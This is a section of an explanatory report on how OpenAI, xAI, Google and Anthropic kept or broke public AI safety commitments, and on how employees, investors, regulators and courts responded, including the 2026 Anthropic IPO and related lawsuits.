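### Other promises at OpenAI, xAI and Google

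In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had already secured to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. It set up a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. Leike publicly complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

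Outsiders could not check this promise, even though it had a number in it, because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the team's share. They learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a journalist. An auditor with access to the company's computing records could have found it much sooner.

xAI missed its own deadline for finishing its safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and gave itself three months to revise it, but the final version came out in August. The delay had no obvious effect on the company's standing, and in September 2026 xAI was one of only six companies to sign the White House Accord. By then its grade in the AI Safety Index had fallen to an F. Reviewers found nothing in its framework that connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

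Like Anthropic, Google rewrote a promise. In 2018 it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge from its published principles. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also given up earlier bans on military uses. Dropping these promises let the companies compete for defence contracts, so they stood to gain as well as avoid a cost.

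### What customers and staff did

There is little sign that customers punish developers for weakening safety policies. Many would not know a policy had changed. A promise to pause also mostly protects people other than the customer, who might prefer a developer that keeps releasing better models. Nobody seems to have studied how weakening a safety policy affects a company's sales.

Employees have reacted more visibly. OpenAI lost Leike, a leading researcher, over its treatment of his team, and within weeks he joined Anthropic, a rival.

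Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

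On October 8 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit. If many did, developers would lose people who are hard to replace, but they would also lose the employees most likely to object to the next broken promise or tell outsiders about it.

Robinson's resignation is useful evidence because he knew how OpenAI produced the reports that outsiders read. But two resignations are weak evidence of how thousands of other employees see their companies, and both men's complaints were broader than any one promise. To measure the harm to developers, outsiders would need to know how many people left or turned down jobs over safety, and whether the companies struggled to replace them.

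### What investors did

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

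More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include safety researchers, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of telling investors that self-improvement is a core advantage.

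The signatories' charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges is partly wrong, because Anthropic announced the February change on its website and gave its reasons, which are also its main published answer to the charge. The verdict that Anthropic is unsafe is compatible with its first place in the AI Safety Index, because the best grade was only a C+. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the index, signed the statement.

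The statement did not stop Anthropic from raising about $81 billion the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The rise in the share price doesn't prove that investors ignored safety, for several reasons:

- Banks usually price new shares below what buyers will pay. By the finance scholar Jay Ritter's count, the average first-day gain in the United States since 1980 is close to 19%, so 17% is ordinary.
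- The statement contained little news. Investors had known about the February change for nine months and could have allowed for it in what they were willing to pay.
- Nobody can observe the price without the statement. It might have risen by 20%.
- Some investors may have taken the criticism seriously but thought Anthropic was still safer than its competitors, or expected a less cautious company to make more money.

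Later share prices are little help in judging whether the statement lowered Anthropic's value. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), and by December 4 they were about 45% above it. If the statement had lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the loss would have been $15 billion, far more than any fine under American AI law, but nobody could have detected it among swings this large.

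### What regulators and courts did

The White House and Seoul commitments carried no penalties for companies that fell short. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that ignores its published safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The law may also not cover the promises the public knows best. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. If it broke a promise that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, California might have no grounds to fine it under the framework rule. Officials could still pursue a company for deceiving its customers, as the Federal Trade Commission did with TRUSTe. That would be easier if the company had lied about its existing safeguards than if it had changed its mind about a future pause.

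Courts can impose much larger costs. The Future of Life Institute cites a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety, 375 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame partly on chatbots. But these cases arose from harm to particular people. A developer that drops a promise to pause may never harm anyone who could sue, or may cause harm only when it is too late for a lawsuit to help.

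On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models before harm occurs. As evidence of the danger, they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

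If a court order in such a case would halve Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, even a 1% chance of it would be equivalent to an expected loss of $7.5 billion. But the order would stop companies whether or not they had kept their promises, so the lawsuit gives them little reason to keep any particular promise. It may also lead executives to stop warning the public.

### Promises kept at a cost

Developers have kept some promises that made their products more expensive or less convenient. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the danger threshold for weapons. The safeguards include filters that check conversations for help with weapons, and Anthropic's researchers had reported that a prototype increased the computing power needed for each answer by 23.7%. The company had also made the standard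 slightly easier to meet that month by no longer requiring its security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It had no definitive proof that its new ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as high-risk under its own framework and applied the stricter safeguards this required. In both cases, a looser reading of the test results would have saved the company money, and outsiders would have had trouble proving that reading wrong.

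Anthropic has also reported its own breaches. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. These were small failures, but hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered them. The company has since met some of the goals it set in 2026, including launching research projects on unusually strong security. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

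The clearest sacrifice a developer has made to keep a promise came in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused to remove its two existing limits, against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost the contract. No developer has had as clear a financial loss from breaking a promise.

Anthropic's red lines were narrower than many people might have assumed. Reports later linked its model to an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.
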